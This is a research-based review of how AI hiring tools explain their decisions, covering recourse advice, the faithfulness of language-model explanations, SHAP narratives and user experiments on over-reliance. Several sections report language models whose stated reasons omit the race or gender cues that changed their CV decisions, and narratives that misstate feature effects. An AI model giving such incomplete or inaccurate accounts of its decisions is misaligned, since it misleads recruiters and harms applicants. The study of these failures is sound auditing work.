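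König and colleagues tested the three methods on five artificial datasets and on a causal model that they fitted to real college data to predict first-year grades. They simulated rejected applicants who followed the advice exactly, then retrained the decision model on data in which these applicants made up a third of the records. The table shows by how many percentage points these applicants' acceptance rate fell.

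| Data | Counterfactual explanation | Causal recourse, tailored to the individual | Improvement-focused recourse |
|---|---|---|---|
| College grades | 81 | 81 | 0 |
| Artificial data, largest fall | 98 | 98 | 0 |
| Artificial data, smallest fall | 1 | 16 | 0 |

The researchers set up the test so that changing an effect took less effort than changing a cause, which pushed the first two methods towards advice like the GitHub example. The falls therefore show how bad the results can be when faking is easy and everyone follows the advice, but they do not predict outcomes for real applicants, some of whom would ignore the advice or follow only part of it.

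Even advice that targets a real cause can fail. In one of their constructed cases, 55 per cent of applicants with a degree are qualified, and the model accepts any group in which at least half are qualified. The rejected applicants have no degree and tend to be less self-reliant, a trait the model cannot observe directly. If they all get degrees, only about 18 per cent of them become qualified. Once these new degree holders make up 20 per cent of the training data, the share of qualified people among all degree holders falls to about 43 per cent, and the retrained model rejects everyone with a degree, including people who already had one and whom the old model would have accepted.

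König and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if neither the model nor the advice uses effects such as GitHub activity. But leaving effects out may make the model much less accurate, because they are often good evidence of skill. König and colleagues advise organisations to recommend only changes that can improve a person's qualifications.

To follow that advice, an employer has to know which features cause good performance, and it can't learn this from the model or a counterfactual search. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) gives the example of a rejected applicant who learns that one more internship would have got her an interview. The employer can confirm that by rerunning the model, but it needs evidence about people who have done internships to know whether another one would make her better at the job.

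## Explanations written by language models in screening tools

Employers now use large language models (programs that learn to write from huge amounts of text) to screen CVs, so recruiters increasingly receive written paragraphs as explanations. These are harder to check than counterfactual explanations. Two quite different products can show a recruiter the same sentence, such as "strong technical skills, but only two years of leading projects".

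In a self-explaining tool, a language model reads the CV, recommends an interview or a rejection, and writes its own reasons. In a SHAP narrative, a language model puts a conventional model's score and SHAP values into words, so a vendor can check the text against those numbers. A self-explaining tool has no such numbers, so an employer who doubts a reason has to test it by changing the CV and running the tool again.

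### Changing the CV to test a reason

*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) calls an explanation incomplete if it omits a factor that influenced the model's answer, and unsound if it cites a factor that did not. In the paper's example, a language model compares two applicants for a nursing job, a compassionate man of 54 and a woman of 26 with excellent problem-solving skills, and favours the woman by 74 per cent to 26. Suppose the model cited only her problem-solving skills. Its explanation would be incomplete if swapping the two ages changed the percentages, and unsound if deleting her problem-solving skills left them unchanged.

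A counterfactual test can check for both faults. The tester changes the factor the explanation cites, then something it left out, such as the candidate's name, and sees whether each change affects the decision. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same CV can get different decisions, as field tests of deployed tools have also found. The tester therefore has to run every version many times. Here are invented results for 20 runs of each version.

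| Version of the CV | Rejections | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 17 | 3 |
| Six years of leading projects instead of two | 5 | 15 |
| Different name | 16 | 4 |

The cited factor clearly matters, but the result for the name proves little. Even if the name has no effect and the tool recommends an interview 15 per cent of the time, it will recommend four or more interviews in 20 runs about 35 per cent of the time. Running each version only once would be worse, because two runs of the unchanged CV would differ about a quarter of the time, and the tester could easily mistake such a difference for discrimination.

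With 500 runs of each version, the same rates would give 75 interviews for the unchanged CV and 100 for the CV with the different name. A gap that large would arise by chance only about 4 per cent of the time. *Thought Branches* (2025) reports 500 runs for each version of each CV in a study of how a small language model, Qwen3-8B, assesses applicants for an IT job. Developers can switch off most of the randomness, but a borderline decision may then depend on trivial details of wording. The tester therefore still needs several names and many CVs.

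A cited factor may have mattered even if changing it doesn't change the decision. A tool might reject a candidate both for too little leadership and for a missing degree, and correcting only one would leave her rejected. The tester should therefore also correct both together.

It is easier to check only whether the reason matches the CV. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of CV screening by language models, includes such a check and warns that it does not establish whether an explanation reflects the model's internal computation. For example, if the CV shows two years of leading projects, a reason that mentions two years matches it, even if the tool would also have rejected the candidate with ten years.

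### Reasons that never mention race or gender

Early studies, such as Turpin and colleagues' *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), added cues that biased a model's answers and then checked whether its explanations mentioned them. In hiring, a tester could add a note that a colleague likes the candidate. If the note changes the recommendation but the model's stated reasons mention only skills, the explanation is incomplete. Such cues have become less useful for testing because they bias recent models less often.

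Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, varied a cue that appears on every CV, the candidate's name. They put names suggesting a Black or white man or woman on 111 real CVs from IT workers and told language models to screen them. Every prompt also told the model not to discriminate. With short, simple prompts, the models treated the groups almost equally. Interview rates differed by up to 12 per cent when the researchers added a real company's name, location and description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. The gaps consistently favoured Black over white candidates and women over men.

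The researchers then searched the written reasoning of three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) in the settings where the decisions were biased. Neither keyword searches nor a review by GPT-4o found any mention of race or gender. They looked more closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, a model trained to reason before answering. Its decisions on 63 CVs changed with the race or gender that the name suggested, but its reasoning never mentioned either.

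Some of those 63 changes could be due to chance, as the invented numbers illustrate, but chance would not explain an interview rate 10 to 11 per cent higher for Black and for female candidates. The missing mentions show that the explanations were incomplete, but the reasons they gave may still have been sound. A name is most likely to change the decision when a candidate is near the borderline, and she may be there because she has too little experience.

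Removing names would not solve the problem. Karvonen and Marks also tested anonymous CVs that listed membership of a college's alumni network. Several models favoured candidates from Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown and Emory. The researchers concede that a college can also signal prestige or region, but the gap shrank when they neutralised the patterns inside the models that correspond to race.

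These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the prompts contained no detailed job descriptions, so the gaps may be larger or smaller in a current tool. An employer would have to repeat the test on its own tool to find out.

### Reasons that help predict other decisions

More recent evidence is more favorable to self-explanations. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do with similar cases, a form of simulatability. They tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on seven datasets. One covered employees who might resign, and the others three medical conditions, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas.

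For the resignation data, a model receives a short employee profile, predicts whether the employee will leave soon, and explains its answer. The profile might describe a young woman in an entry-level research job who does no overtime. A second model receives the same profile and answer, plus another profile from the data that differs in at most two features. It predicts the first model's answer for the other employee, once without the explanation and once with it. Because both profiles come from the data, the test avoids the impossible records that deleting features can produce.

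Mayne and colleagues measure the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

$$\text{NSG}=\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}$$

Normalised simulatability gain (NSG) is the share of the gap to perfect prediction that the explanations close. For GPT-5.2, the explanations raised accuracy from 72.5 to 82.1 per cent, an NSG of 35 per cent. NSG ranged from 11 to 37 per cent across the 18 models, and from 6 per cent on the moral dilemmas to 43 per cent on the diabetes data. With the smallest model, the explanations gave no clear benefit on the resignation data.

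Randomness in the models' answers explains only part of the shortfall. Mayne and colleagues ran two of the models repeatedly and calculated that an observer who always knew the most likely answer would score 78 per cent for one model and 91 per cent for the other. The explanations scored about 35 per cent for both.

Between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictor models got the answer wrong after reading them. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

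Most of the gain came from information that another capable model could supply by guessing why someone would give a particular answer. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one that a different model had written for the same answer, and these substitutes achieved about nine-tenths of the original gain (31.7 against 35.9 per cent for the GPT-5 family, for example). The remaining difference was consistent across all five families, and the authors take it as evidence that models have some special access to their own reasoning.

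### How both results can be true

The two studies test different properties of an explanation.

| | Predicting other answers | Changing the name |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the explanation improve predictions about similar cases? | Does the explanation mention race or gender when the name changed the decision? |
| What differs between cases | Up to two features of any kind | Only the race or gender that the name suggests |
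| Cases counted | All pairs | Only CVs whose decision changed |
| Result | 11 to 37 per cent of the possible improvement | No mention in any of 63 CVs |

Explanations can do well on one test and fail the other. Suppose an observer correctly predicts a tool's decisions on 70 of 100 similar CVs without explanations and on 80 with them, which is a third fewer errors. If a different name would have changed the decision on five of those CVs, all five could be among the 20 that the observer still gets wrong. Overall accuracy improves because most decisions depend on matters such as experience, which the explanations cover.

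In the income data, Mayne and colleagues found that explanations were more often misleading when the two people differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in protected traits (sex, race or age). This is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't contradict Karvonen and Marks's findings, because Mayne and colleagues did not single out the cases where sex or race had changed the answer.

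An HR manager could therefore use the reasons a tool gives to form a rough idea of how it weighs skills and experience. But reasons that don't mention gender are no evidence that gender played no part, so she should change the candidates' names and rerun the tool to check.

### Self-written reasons compared with attributions in words

The form of an explanation also affects how much it helps. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) compared explanations that three small language models wrote for their own answers with attributions that software had put into words. The models answered questions about short encyclopedia passages. A fourth model, GPT-5-mini, then predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage, with and without the explanation. The table shows how many percentage points each type of explanation added to the share of exactly correct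 predictions, averaged over the three models.

| Explanation | Gain |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer | 21.5 |
| Fixed template quoting the most influential sentence | 13.8 |
| Short justification written after the answer | 3.5 |
| Most influential passage, rewritten fluently by a language model | 2.1 |
| Fixed template naming the most influential word | −0.3 |

The short justification, which most resembles the reason shown on a hiring dashboard, helped little. Step-by-step reasoning helped much more, but partly because it contained facts from the passage that were useful for the next question. Reasoning from Llama-3-8B improved predictions of its own answers by 24 points and predictions of the other two models' answers by 18 points on average.

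Rewriting the attributions as fluent prose removed most of their benefit. The rewriting model had to express the evidence in one concise sentence, so it may have dropped details that the template quoted in full. The task was reading comprehension, which is very different from CV screening, but the result suggests that vendors who rewrite attributions this way risk making them less useful.

### Errors in SHAP narratives

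*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) measured how accurately language models describe SHAP values. One of its four datasets came from a survey of 1,174 private-sector employees in Saudi Arabia. A conventional model predicted who would leave, and the researchers imagined that the employer would refuse them a promotion. For each of 100 of these employees, five language models received the employee's record, the three features with the largest SHAP values and the direction of each feature's effect, and each wrote the employee an explanation of up to 250 words.

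The researchers checked whether each narrative stated the employee's data correctly (values), correctly described each feature as raising or lowering the risk (signs), and put the features in the right order of importance (ranks).

| Language model | Values | Signs | Ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.9% | 99.3% | 96.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 98.0% | 81.0% |
| Mistral Large | 98.0% | 92.3% | 85.0% |
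| GPT-4o mini | 94.6% | 64.0% | 87.3% |
| Ministral 14B | 93.0% | 71.7% | 79.3% |

The two cheapest models, at the bottom of the table, got the direction wrong for about a third of the features. Across the four datasets, 86 per cent of sign errors presented a point in the person's favour as a reason for the refusal. The clearest case was work experience. Having one to five years of it always lowered the predicted risk of leaving, but 37 of 39 GPT-4o mini narratives presented it as raising the risk, on the grounds that greater experience "correlates with stability and commitment". This reasoning sounds sensible, so a recruiter would be unlikely to notice the mistake.

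Some narratives also changed the facts. In explanations for employees who had outside job offers, GPT-4o mini wrote that they had few and that this might show a lack of confidence in their current role. Having few offers was typical of the staff who would have been promoted, and the model had copied that value into these employees' explanations by mistake.

These errors affected women and younger employees more often. In the Saudi data, 53 per cent of the women and 26 per cent of the men had one to five years of experience. GPT-4o mini therefore described the direction of the most important feature correctly for 37 per cent of women and 70 per cent of men. It was right for 34 per cent of employees aged 21 to 30, compared with 67 per cent of older staff.

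To find the cause, the researchers ran a counterfactual test on the language model. They labelled the younger employees as older, changed nothing else in their records and generated new narratives. Accuracy hardly changed (from 34 to 32 per cent), so the model was reacting to the years of experience, not the stated age. Hiding age and gender would not have fixed the problem, and it made some errors worse. The narratives for women stated 96 per cent of values correctly when the model received their protected traits and 84 per cent when it did not.

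Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 showed no significant differences in accuracy between groups, largely because they made so few errors. The content of their narratives could still differ by group. In data on law school applicants, 38 per cent of Claude's narratives for non-white applicants included a statement that gender and race had played no role, compared with 12 per cent for white applicants. Because of the word limit, narratives with this statement explained less of the applicant's own record.

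Software can run these checks on every narrative before anyone reads it. Van den Bulck and colleagues used another language model to extract the claims and compared them with the SHAP values. When they checked 100 extractions by hand, 94 were entirely correct. They used only one prompt and generated each narrative once, so a vendor should repeat the exercise with its own prompt.

A narrative that passes every check still has the limitations of the SHAP values behind it. The prompt also included a request for advice on what the person should do next. In one fully accurate narrative, the advice to a loan applicant was that the most effective step would be to ask for a much shorter loan. SHAP values cannot establish which step would be most effective, as the years-of-experience example with models A and B showed, and the accuracy checks did not test this advice.

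### Good writing and corrupted data

Accurate and readable narratives may also fail to improve judgments. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested narratives from a method that had scored highly for plausibility, coherence and comprehensibility in earlier work. The judges were GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, the language models that had written the narratives, and no people took part. They assessed forecasts of one household's weekly electricity use, always with the SHAP values and either with or without the narrative.

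| Task | Correct without narrative | Correct with narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how far off the forecast is | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| Predict how the forecast moves when three inputs change | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after studying five solved examples, with or without narratives | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise a forecast from sound data as reliable | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Recognise a forecast from corrupted data as unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

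Only the last difference is statistically significant. With 60 test weeks, the study could have missed a modest benefit from the narratives in the other tasks. But the last two rows show that the narratives made the judges more likely to answer "reliable", whether or not the forecast was reliable.

Lukassen and colleagues also argue that the mere presence of text makes judges more confident. In a separate comparison, average confidence on a five-point scale was 3.81 without a narrative, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with one written for a different week. These differences are small, and the increase for the wrong narrative was just short of statistical significance. The finding about corrupted data is stronger, but it comes from one kind of corruption and has not yet been tested on human readers.

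The same failure could easily happen in hiring. If software misreads a CV and records 30 years of experience for a 24-year-old, SHAP may correctly attribute her high score to experience, and a language model may then write a convincing paragraph about her long career. Lukassen and colleagues suggest showing the reader a separate warning before the narrative when a record looks unlike the training data.

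## Experiments with lay users

Learning how people respond to an explanation requires experiments with people, because tests with language models as judges cannot show this. Researchers usually recruit members of the public through online platforms, give them a task and a model's advice, and show an explanation to only some of them. The best-known of these experiments date from 2018 to 2023. People have had more practice with AI advice since then, so the effects may be larger or smaller today.

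### What the experiments measure

The claim that explanations help users can refer to any of five outcomes.

| Outcome | Typical measure |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction and trust | Ratings of statements such as "This explanation was helpful" |
| Comprehension | Questions about the explanation that have right answers |
| Simulatability | Predictions of the model's output for new cases |
| Accuracy of the joint decision | Share of correct decisions after people have seen the model's advice |
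| Appropriate reliance | Following right advice and overruling wrong advice, scored separately |

An explanation can improve a user's satisfaction, ability to predict the model's decisions, or ability to recognize its errors without improving the other two. A recruiter may like an explanation because it is short and clear, yet learn nothing from it. She may also learn to predict the model's decisions perfectly and still not know which ones are wrong, because recognizing errors takes knowledge of the job and the applicants.

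People working with a model can become more accurate simply because they defer to a model that is better at the task. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu et al., 2020) found this pattern in earlier studies that had credited explanations with better decisions. In one of them, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51 per cent of the time alone and 75 per cent with a model's help. The model alone was right 87 per cent of the time, so participants would have done better to accept all its answers without reading the explanations.

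Average accuracy can also hide harm. Suppose recruiters judge 100 applicants as suitable or unsuitable, with advice from a model that is right about 80 of them. These are invented results:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the model when it was right (80 applicants) | 60 | 68 |
| Followed the model when it was wrong (20 applicants) | 8 | 16 |
| Correct decisions | 72 | 72 |

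A decision is correct if the recruiter follows right advice or overrules wrong advice. Without explanations, recruiters follow right advice 60 times and overrule wrong advice 12 times. With explanations, they do so 68 and 4 times. The total is 72 correct decisions in both cases, but explanations double over-reliance, the share of wrong advice that people follow, from 40 to 80 per cent. If the model were right about only 60 of the next 100 applicants and recruiters followed right and wrong advice at the same rates as before, they would make 69 correct decisions without explanations and 59 with them.

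Even these counts treat every agreement as reliance, although a recruiter may have reached the same decision before she saw the advice. Researchers therefore often ask for a decision before and after they show the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance, 20 of which used this two-step design. Ten of the studies report relative AI reliance, which measures how often people who were wrong at first switch to the model's right answer. Its counterpart, relative self-reliance, measures how often people who were right at first keep their answer when the model is wrong.

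### A model with nothing hidden

If explanations fail because they are unfaithful, showing people the model itself should solve the problem. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, with four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments. The model was a simple formula that used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Some participants saw the formula and its predictions, others saw only the predictions, and in the first two experiments a further group had no model.

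The first experiment had 1,250 participants. For each apartment, those with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. People who could see the two-feature formula were the best at guessing its predictions. But they followed those predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-feature model with its formula hidden, although following the model exactly would have made them more accurate on average. People who saw all eight features and their weights were the worst at guessing the model's predictions and made the largest errors in their own estimates.

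Participants also saw an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 per bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not. On a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people who saw the formula made worse estimates than people whose formula was hidden, and both groups did worse than people who had no model. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the US median, gave much the same results.

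Two later experiments suggest that the harm came from how the information was presented. In the third, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they heard about the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected its mistakes better than before. In the fourth, a note pointing out that an apartment was unusual almost removed the difference between people who saw the formula and people who didn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula overloaded people with information, so they overlooked the unusual number of bathrooms. A recruiter studying a long bar chart of attributions could similarly overlook an impossible date in a CV, and a warning about the date might help her more than the chart.

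### Explanations as persuasion

Bansal and colleagues designed the main experiment on over-reliance so that people and the model were about equally skilled, and deferring to the model would not be the best strategy. The 1,626 participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school entrance test. The comparison group saw the model's recommendation and its confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation, which for the reviews was usually words selected by LIME.

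On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the model 84 per cent. When people saw the model's recommendation and confidence, they were right 89 per cent of the time, better than either alone. Highlighting the words behind the recommendation gave 88 per cent. Explanations produced no significant improvement on any of the three tasks.

The averages hid the pattern shown in the invented table above. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, explanations raised accuracy by 5 per cent when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the model's mistakes about books were easy to see, so people learned to ignore it.

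They also showed participants arguments for the second-best answer whenever the model was unsure. Participants then agreed less often with its uncertain recommendations, but their accuracy did not improve significantly.

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) later reported a similar problem with explanations that users can explore in conversation. Participants' greater trust and sense of understanding partly explained an increase in over-reliance. Those who scored higher on a test of their understanding of the features made better decisions, but they also relied on the system more. These correlations do not establish that trust caused the over-reliance.

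### When checking the answer is easy

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking advice against the ease of accepting it. If checking an explanation takes as long as doing the task, many people won't check it. The researchers tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who had to pick which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI gave answers the researchers had prepared, naming the correct exit 80 per cent of the time.

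The explanation was a route to the exit that the AI had chosen. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

| Explanation | Over-reliance compared with advice alone |
|---|---|
| Highlighted route, small or medium maze | No clear difference |
| Highlighted route, large maze | Lower |
| Route in words ("left, up, right"), any size | No clear difference |
| Highlighted route that turns blue after crossing a wall, large maze | Lower, with an average of 0% |

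The last result comes from only 15 people, but a separate experiment with 114 people again found that ordinary highlighting reduced over-reliance in large mazes. In that experiment, raising the bonus for each correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced over-reliance. Explanations can therefore help when the task is hard, checking is easy and people have a reason to check.

A highlighted route through a maze is an unusually good explanation because people can use it to check the answer without knowing anything about the AI. If the route reaches an exit without crossing a wall, that exit is correct. A recruiter cannot use a SHAP value of +25 for experience to check whether a candidate deserves an interview. The nearest equivalent to the route in hiring might be a reason that can be checked against the CV, such as "no nursing licence listed". A recruiter could do this in seconds and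 catch a misread document, but she still couldn't tell whether the model's overall ranking was sound.

The review by Raees and Papangelis classes feature-based explanations as having no effect on appropriate reliance, although it cites only two studies for this and does not pool their results. It lists "cognitive forcing" (making people think before they accept advice, for example by delaying the explanation) as helpful. But Vasconcelos and colleagues report that in one study such measures reduced acceptance of correct advice as well as wrong advice, so their net benefit was unclear.

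### Predicting a model from counterfactuals

Counterfactuals have only slightly improved people's predictions of a model's decisions. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, showed 127 people an app that decided whether someone was over the alcohol limit for driving. One group read counterfactuals, such as "John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4". A second group read causal explanations, such as "John is over the limit because he drank 4 units", and a third read only the decision. Participants predicted the app's decisions for 40 people, getting feedback after each prediction, and then for another 40 without feedback or explanations.

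| | Counterfactual | Causal | Decision only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 63.6% | 61.4% | 59.0% |
| Satisfaction (total of ratings) | 27.8 | 22.8 | 25.9 |
| Trust (total of ratings) | 26.2 | 20.2 | 23.1 |

People who saw counterfactuals made about two more correct predictions in every 40 than people who saw only the decision. The accuracy of the group given causal explanations did not differ significantly from that of either other group. Yet people were clearly less satisfied with causal explanations than with counterfactuals, and trusted the app less when it gave causal ones. A satisfaction survey would therefore have suggested a large difference in quality between two types of explanation that were about equally informative.

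*How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* (Celar and Byrne, 2023) reports the same mismatch in an experiment with 177 people. Participants rated counterfactuals as more helpful than causal explanations but predicted the app's decisions no better after reading them. Knowledge of the subject mattered more. Participants predicted 66 per cent of the drink-driving decisions correctly, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing, but only 56 per cent when the researchers presented the same cases as decisions about whether chemicals were safe to handle.

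In a second experiment, 173 people decided whether they themselves would drive or handle the chemical. Their decisions matched the app's more often after counterfactuals than after causal explanations, but only when the right decision was to go ahead. When the right decision was to refrain, causal explanations did better. Counterfactuals could produce this pattern just by making people more willing to go ahead, so the result is weak evidence that counterfactuals helped people understand the app better.

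People may prefer different explanations in different settings. Ahn and Alikhani (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, asked laypeople to rate six kinds of explanation in written scenarios, such as a refused loan. Ratings varied with the person and the situation, and explanations that compared the decision with an alternative, including counterfactuals, were not generally the easiest to understand or the most popular.

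### Whether people notice a wrong explanation

Readers have to compare an explanation with what the model does to notice that it is unfaithful, but those who see one case at a time can usually check the explanation only against what they already believe.

In two further experiments with 370 people in total, Celar and Byrne reversed every decision the apps made, so that the drink-driving app might declare someone under the limit "because he drank on an empty stomach". Participants rated such explanations as less helpful for drink-driving than for chemicals, where they knew little that could help them spot the mistake.

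Those participants had noticed that the explanation clashed with what they knew about alcohol, but it was arguably faithful to the app. The app reversed every decision, so it treated an empty stomach as a reason to declare someone under the limit. As Celar and Byrne had expected, people also predicted this app's decisions less accurately in the familiar setting, because the decisions conflicted with their knowledge. A recruiter who reads "rejected because of her relevant experience" could likewise dismiss the explanation as a glitch when it accurately describes a faulty model.

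People can also welcome explanations that have no connection with the model. In some of the conditions Bansal and colleagues tested, a researcher chose the highlighted phrases or wrote the arguments, while the model's recommendations stayed the same. On the beer reviews, 70 per cent of participants who saw these human-made explanations found the AI's help useful, compared with 57 per cent of those who saw only its confidence. The gap was similar on the book reviews (65 against 49 per cent) and the logic questions (63 against 45 per cent). Accuracy did not improve significantly. The researchers did not ask participants to identify the human-made explanations, so the ratings do not show whether they could have done so.

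The maze experiments do not settle the question, because wrong answers always came with visibly faulty routes and right answers with sound ones. A cleaner test would pair some right answers with wrong explanations and some wrong answers with right explanations. Raees and Papangelis describe work by Morrison and colleagues that measures reliance in this way. Such a test would measure whether users detect unfaithful explanations only if the "wrong" explanations misdescribed the model, rather than accurately reporting its bad reasons.

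### From crowd workers to professionals

Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used people without relevant expertise. Such experiments isolate the effect of a display well because researchers can randomly assign hundreds of people to different versions of the same screen. The finding that a visible formula can distract people from an unusual case is a reason to test for the same problem on an HR dashboard, but it doesn't show how often recruiters would make that mistake.

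Recruiters also get much less feedback. Bansal and colleagues told participants after each answer whether it was correct, so they could learn when to distrust the model. An employer may need months to find out whether a new hire is good, and it rarely learns how a rejected applicant would have performed. Recruiters could therefore follow bad advice for longer than the participants did.

Professional stakes could make recruiters check advice more or less carefully. The maze experiment with larger bonuses suggests that a recruiter who has to answer for a bad hire will check more carefully. But a recruiter with 200 CVs to clear in an afternoon has little time for each check, and the reasoning of Vasconcelos and colleagues implies that she will accept more advice without checking it.

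Experience should help recruiters spot an implausible recommendation, much as knowledge of alcohol helped people judge the drink-driving app. But it does not directly show them how the model decides. An experienced recruiter who expects a degree to matter may readily accept an explanation that mentions the degree, even if the model never used it.

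## Experiments with HR professionals and hiring tasks

Research on explanations in hiring is still limited. Fabeyo (2025), in *Explainable AI in employment decision-making*, searched for work published since 2016 and kept 22 papers, including legal and technical studies as well as experiments. Some of the experiments recruited HR professionals but showed them invented explanations, while others set a realistic hiring task but gave it to students or crowd workers.

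### Reading a recruiting dashboard

Kalff and Simbeck ran the largest study of HR managers. They started from a screen that a vendor of CV-screening software uses in its advertising. The screen ranks applicants and gives each one a grade and a "skill match". The top-ranked applicant has an A but a much lower skill match than the applicants below, and nothing on the screen explains why.

The researchers rebuilt this screen and made three new versions, each with one kind of explanation. "Important features" listed factors that influenced the result, "What if?" gave counterfactuals, and "Ranking criteria" described the model's general criteria. Each of the 410 managers judged the original screen first and then one of the three new versions, assigned at random.

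The managers rated how trustworthy, transparent, comprehensible and useful each screen was, and whether they could act on it. The average rating rose from 3.10 to 3.31 with important features, from 2.81 to 3.10 with counterfactuals and from 2.85 to 3.11 with ranking criteria. All three increases were statistically significant.

To measure comprehension, Kalff and Simbeck asked managers about five statements, such as "The person in second place has more suitable skills". Managers could answer "yes", "no" or "you can't tell", so guessing would get 1.67 right on average. They also rated their own knowledge of AI, for example whether they could explain how machine learning works, and the researchers sorted them into groups with low (91 people), medium (185) and high (134) AI literacy.

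| Explanation | AI literacy | Correct answers before | Correct answers after | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Important features | Low | 2.70 | 2.48 | .41 |
| | Medium | 2.75 | 2.95 | .33 |
| | High | 1.98 | 3.35 | < .001 |
| Counterfactuals | Low | 2.93 | 2.36 | .031 |
| | Medium | 2.59 | 2.32 | .11 |
| | High | 2.29 | 2.55 | .18 |
| Ranking criteria | Low | 2.73 | 2.17 | .03 |
| | Medium | 2.68 | 2.20 | .004 |
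| | High | 2.48 | 2.04 | .007 |

The last column gives the probability of a change at least this large if the explanation had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when this probability is below .05, as it is for five of the nine results. But if no explanation had any effect, nine independent tests would still produce at least one such result about 37 per cent of the time. A common correction divides .05 by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of about .0056. Only two results fall below it: the gain from important features among managers with high literacy, and the loss from ranking criteria among those with medium literacy.

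The evidence against ranking criteria is stronger than this count suggests, because scores fell in all three groups, each made up of different people. The evidence against counterfactuals is weaker, because scores fell in two groups but rose in the third, and the one significant fall is no longer significant after the correction.

The gain from important features may be partly luck. The managers in that group scored only 1.98 on the original screen, barely better than guessing, while the other two high-literacy groups scored 2.29 and 2.48. Kalff and Simbeck call the result astonishing and suspect that random assignment produced an unusual group. If these managers had started at 2.25, the average of the three groups, they would have gained 1.10 correct answers instead of 1.37. That would still be the largest change in the study, and their final score of 3.35 was the highest of any group.

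Everyone saw the original screen first, so practice or fatigue could also have changed the later scores. No group saw the original screen twice, so the size of that effect is unknown. But because the order was the same for everyone, it cannot easily explain why high-literacy managers averaged 3.35 correct answers after seeing important features and 2.04 after seeing ranking criteria. Comparing the explanations with each other is therefore more reliable than comparing each one with no explanation.

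Another difficulty is that an explanation can change which answer is right. Without an explanation, a manager may correctly answer "you can't tell" to the statement "The data foundation is known", but that answer might be wrong once the screen contains more information. Kalff and Simbeck report only the total number of correct answers, so it is unclear whether managers misread the explanations or overlooked them.

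On the original screen, managers with high self-rated literacy did worse than those with low literacy in all three groups. Kalff and Simbeck suggest that overconfidence explains this. Another possibility is that some people tend to agree with questionnaire items in general, which would raise their literacy rating and make them answer "yes" too often. In either case, an employer shouldn't use a self-rating to decide who can read a dashboard without training.

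The study's screens were mock-ups with no model behind them, so the managers could not have told whether an explanation was faithful. The "important features" explanation also didn't show how strongly each feature counted. The results therefore don't show whether an HR manager would read "degree +35" correctly or make the subtraction error from the worked example.

### Following wrong advice about CVs

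Reading a screen correctly is only useful if it leads to better decisions. *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* (Cecil, Lermer and colleagues, 2024) tested decisions directly in five experiments with 1,403 people. Participants acted as recruiters looking for a head of quality management at a car company. They compared 16 two-page CVs with a list of criteria, which half the applicants met. Most participants also saw advice on each CV, and 75 per cent of it was right.

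In one experiment, 242 HR employees with an average of three years' HR experience had 45 seconds per CV. Without advice, they judged 68.2 per cent of the applicants correctly, the same as students in an otherwise identical experiment. Their accuracy was 71.4 per cent with correct advice and 55.9 per cent with incorrect advice, similar to the students' 72.7 and 57.6 per cent.

Wrong advice therefore lowered the HR employees' accuracy more than right advice raised it. At these rates, the advice would have to be right about 79 per cent of the time before they did better with it than without it. They would have reached 75 per cent accuracy by following every recommendation, but they accepted some of the bad advice and rejected some of the good.

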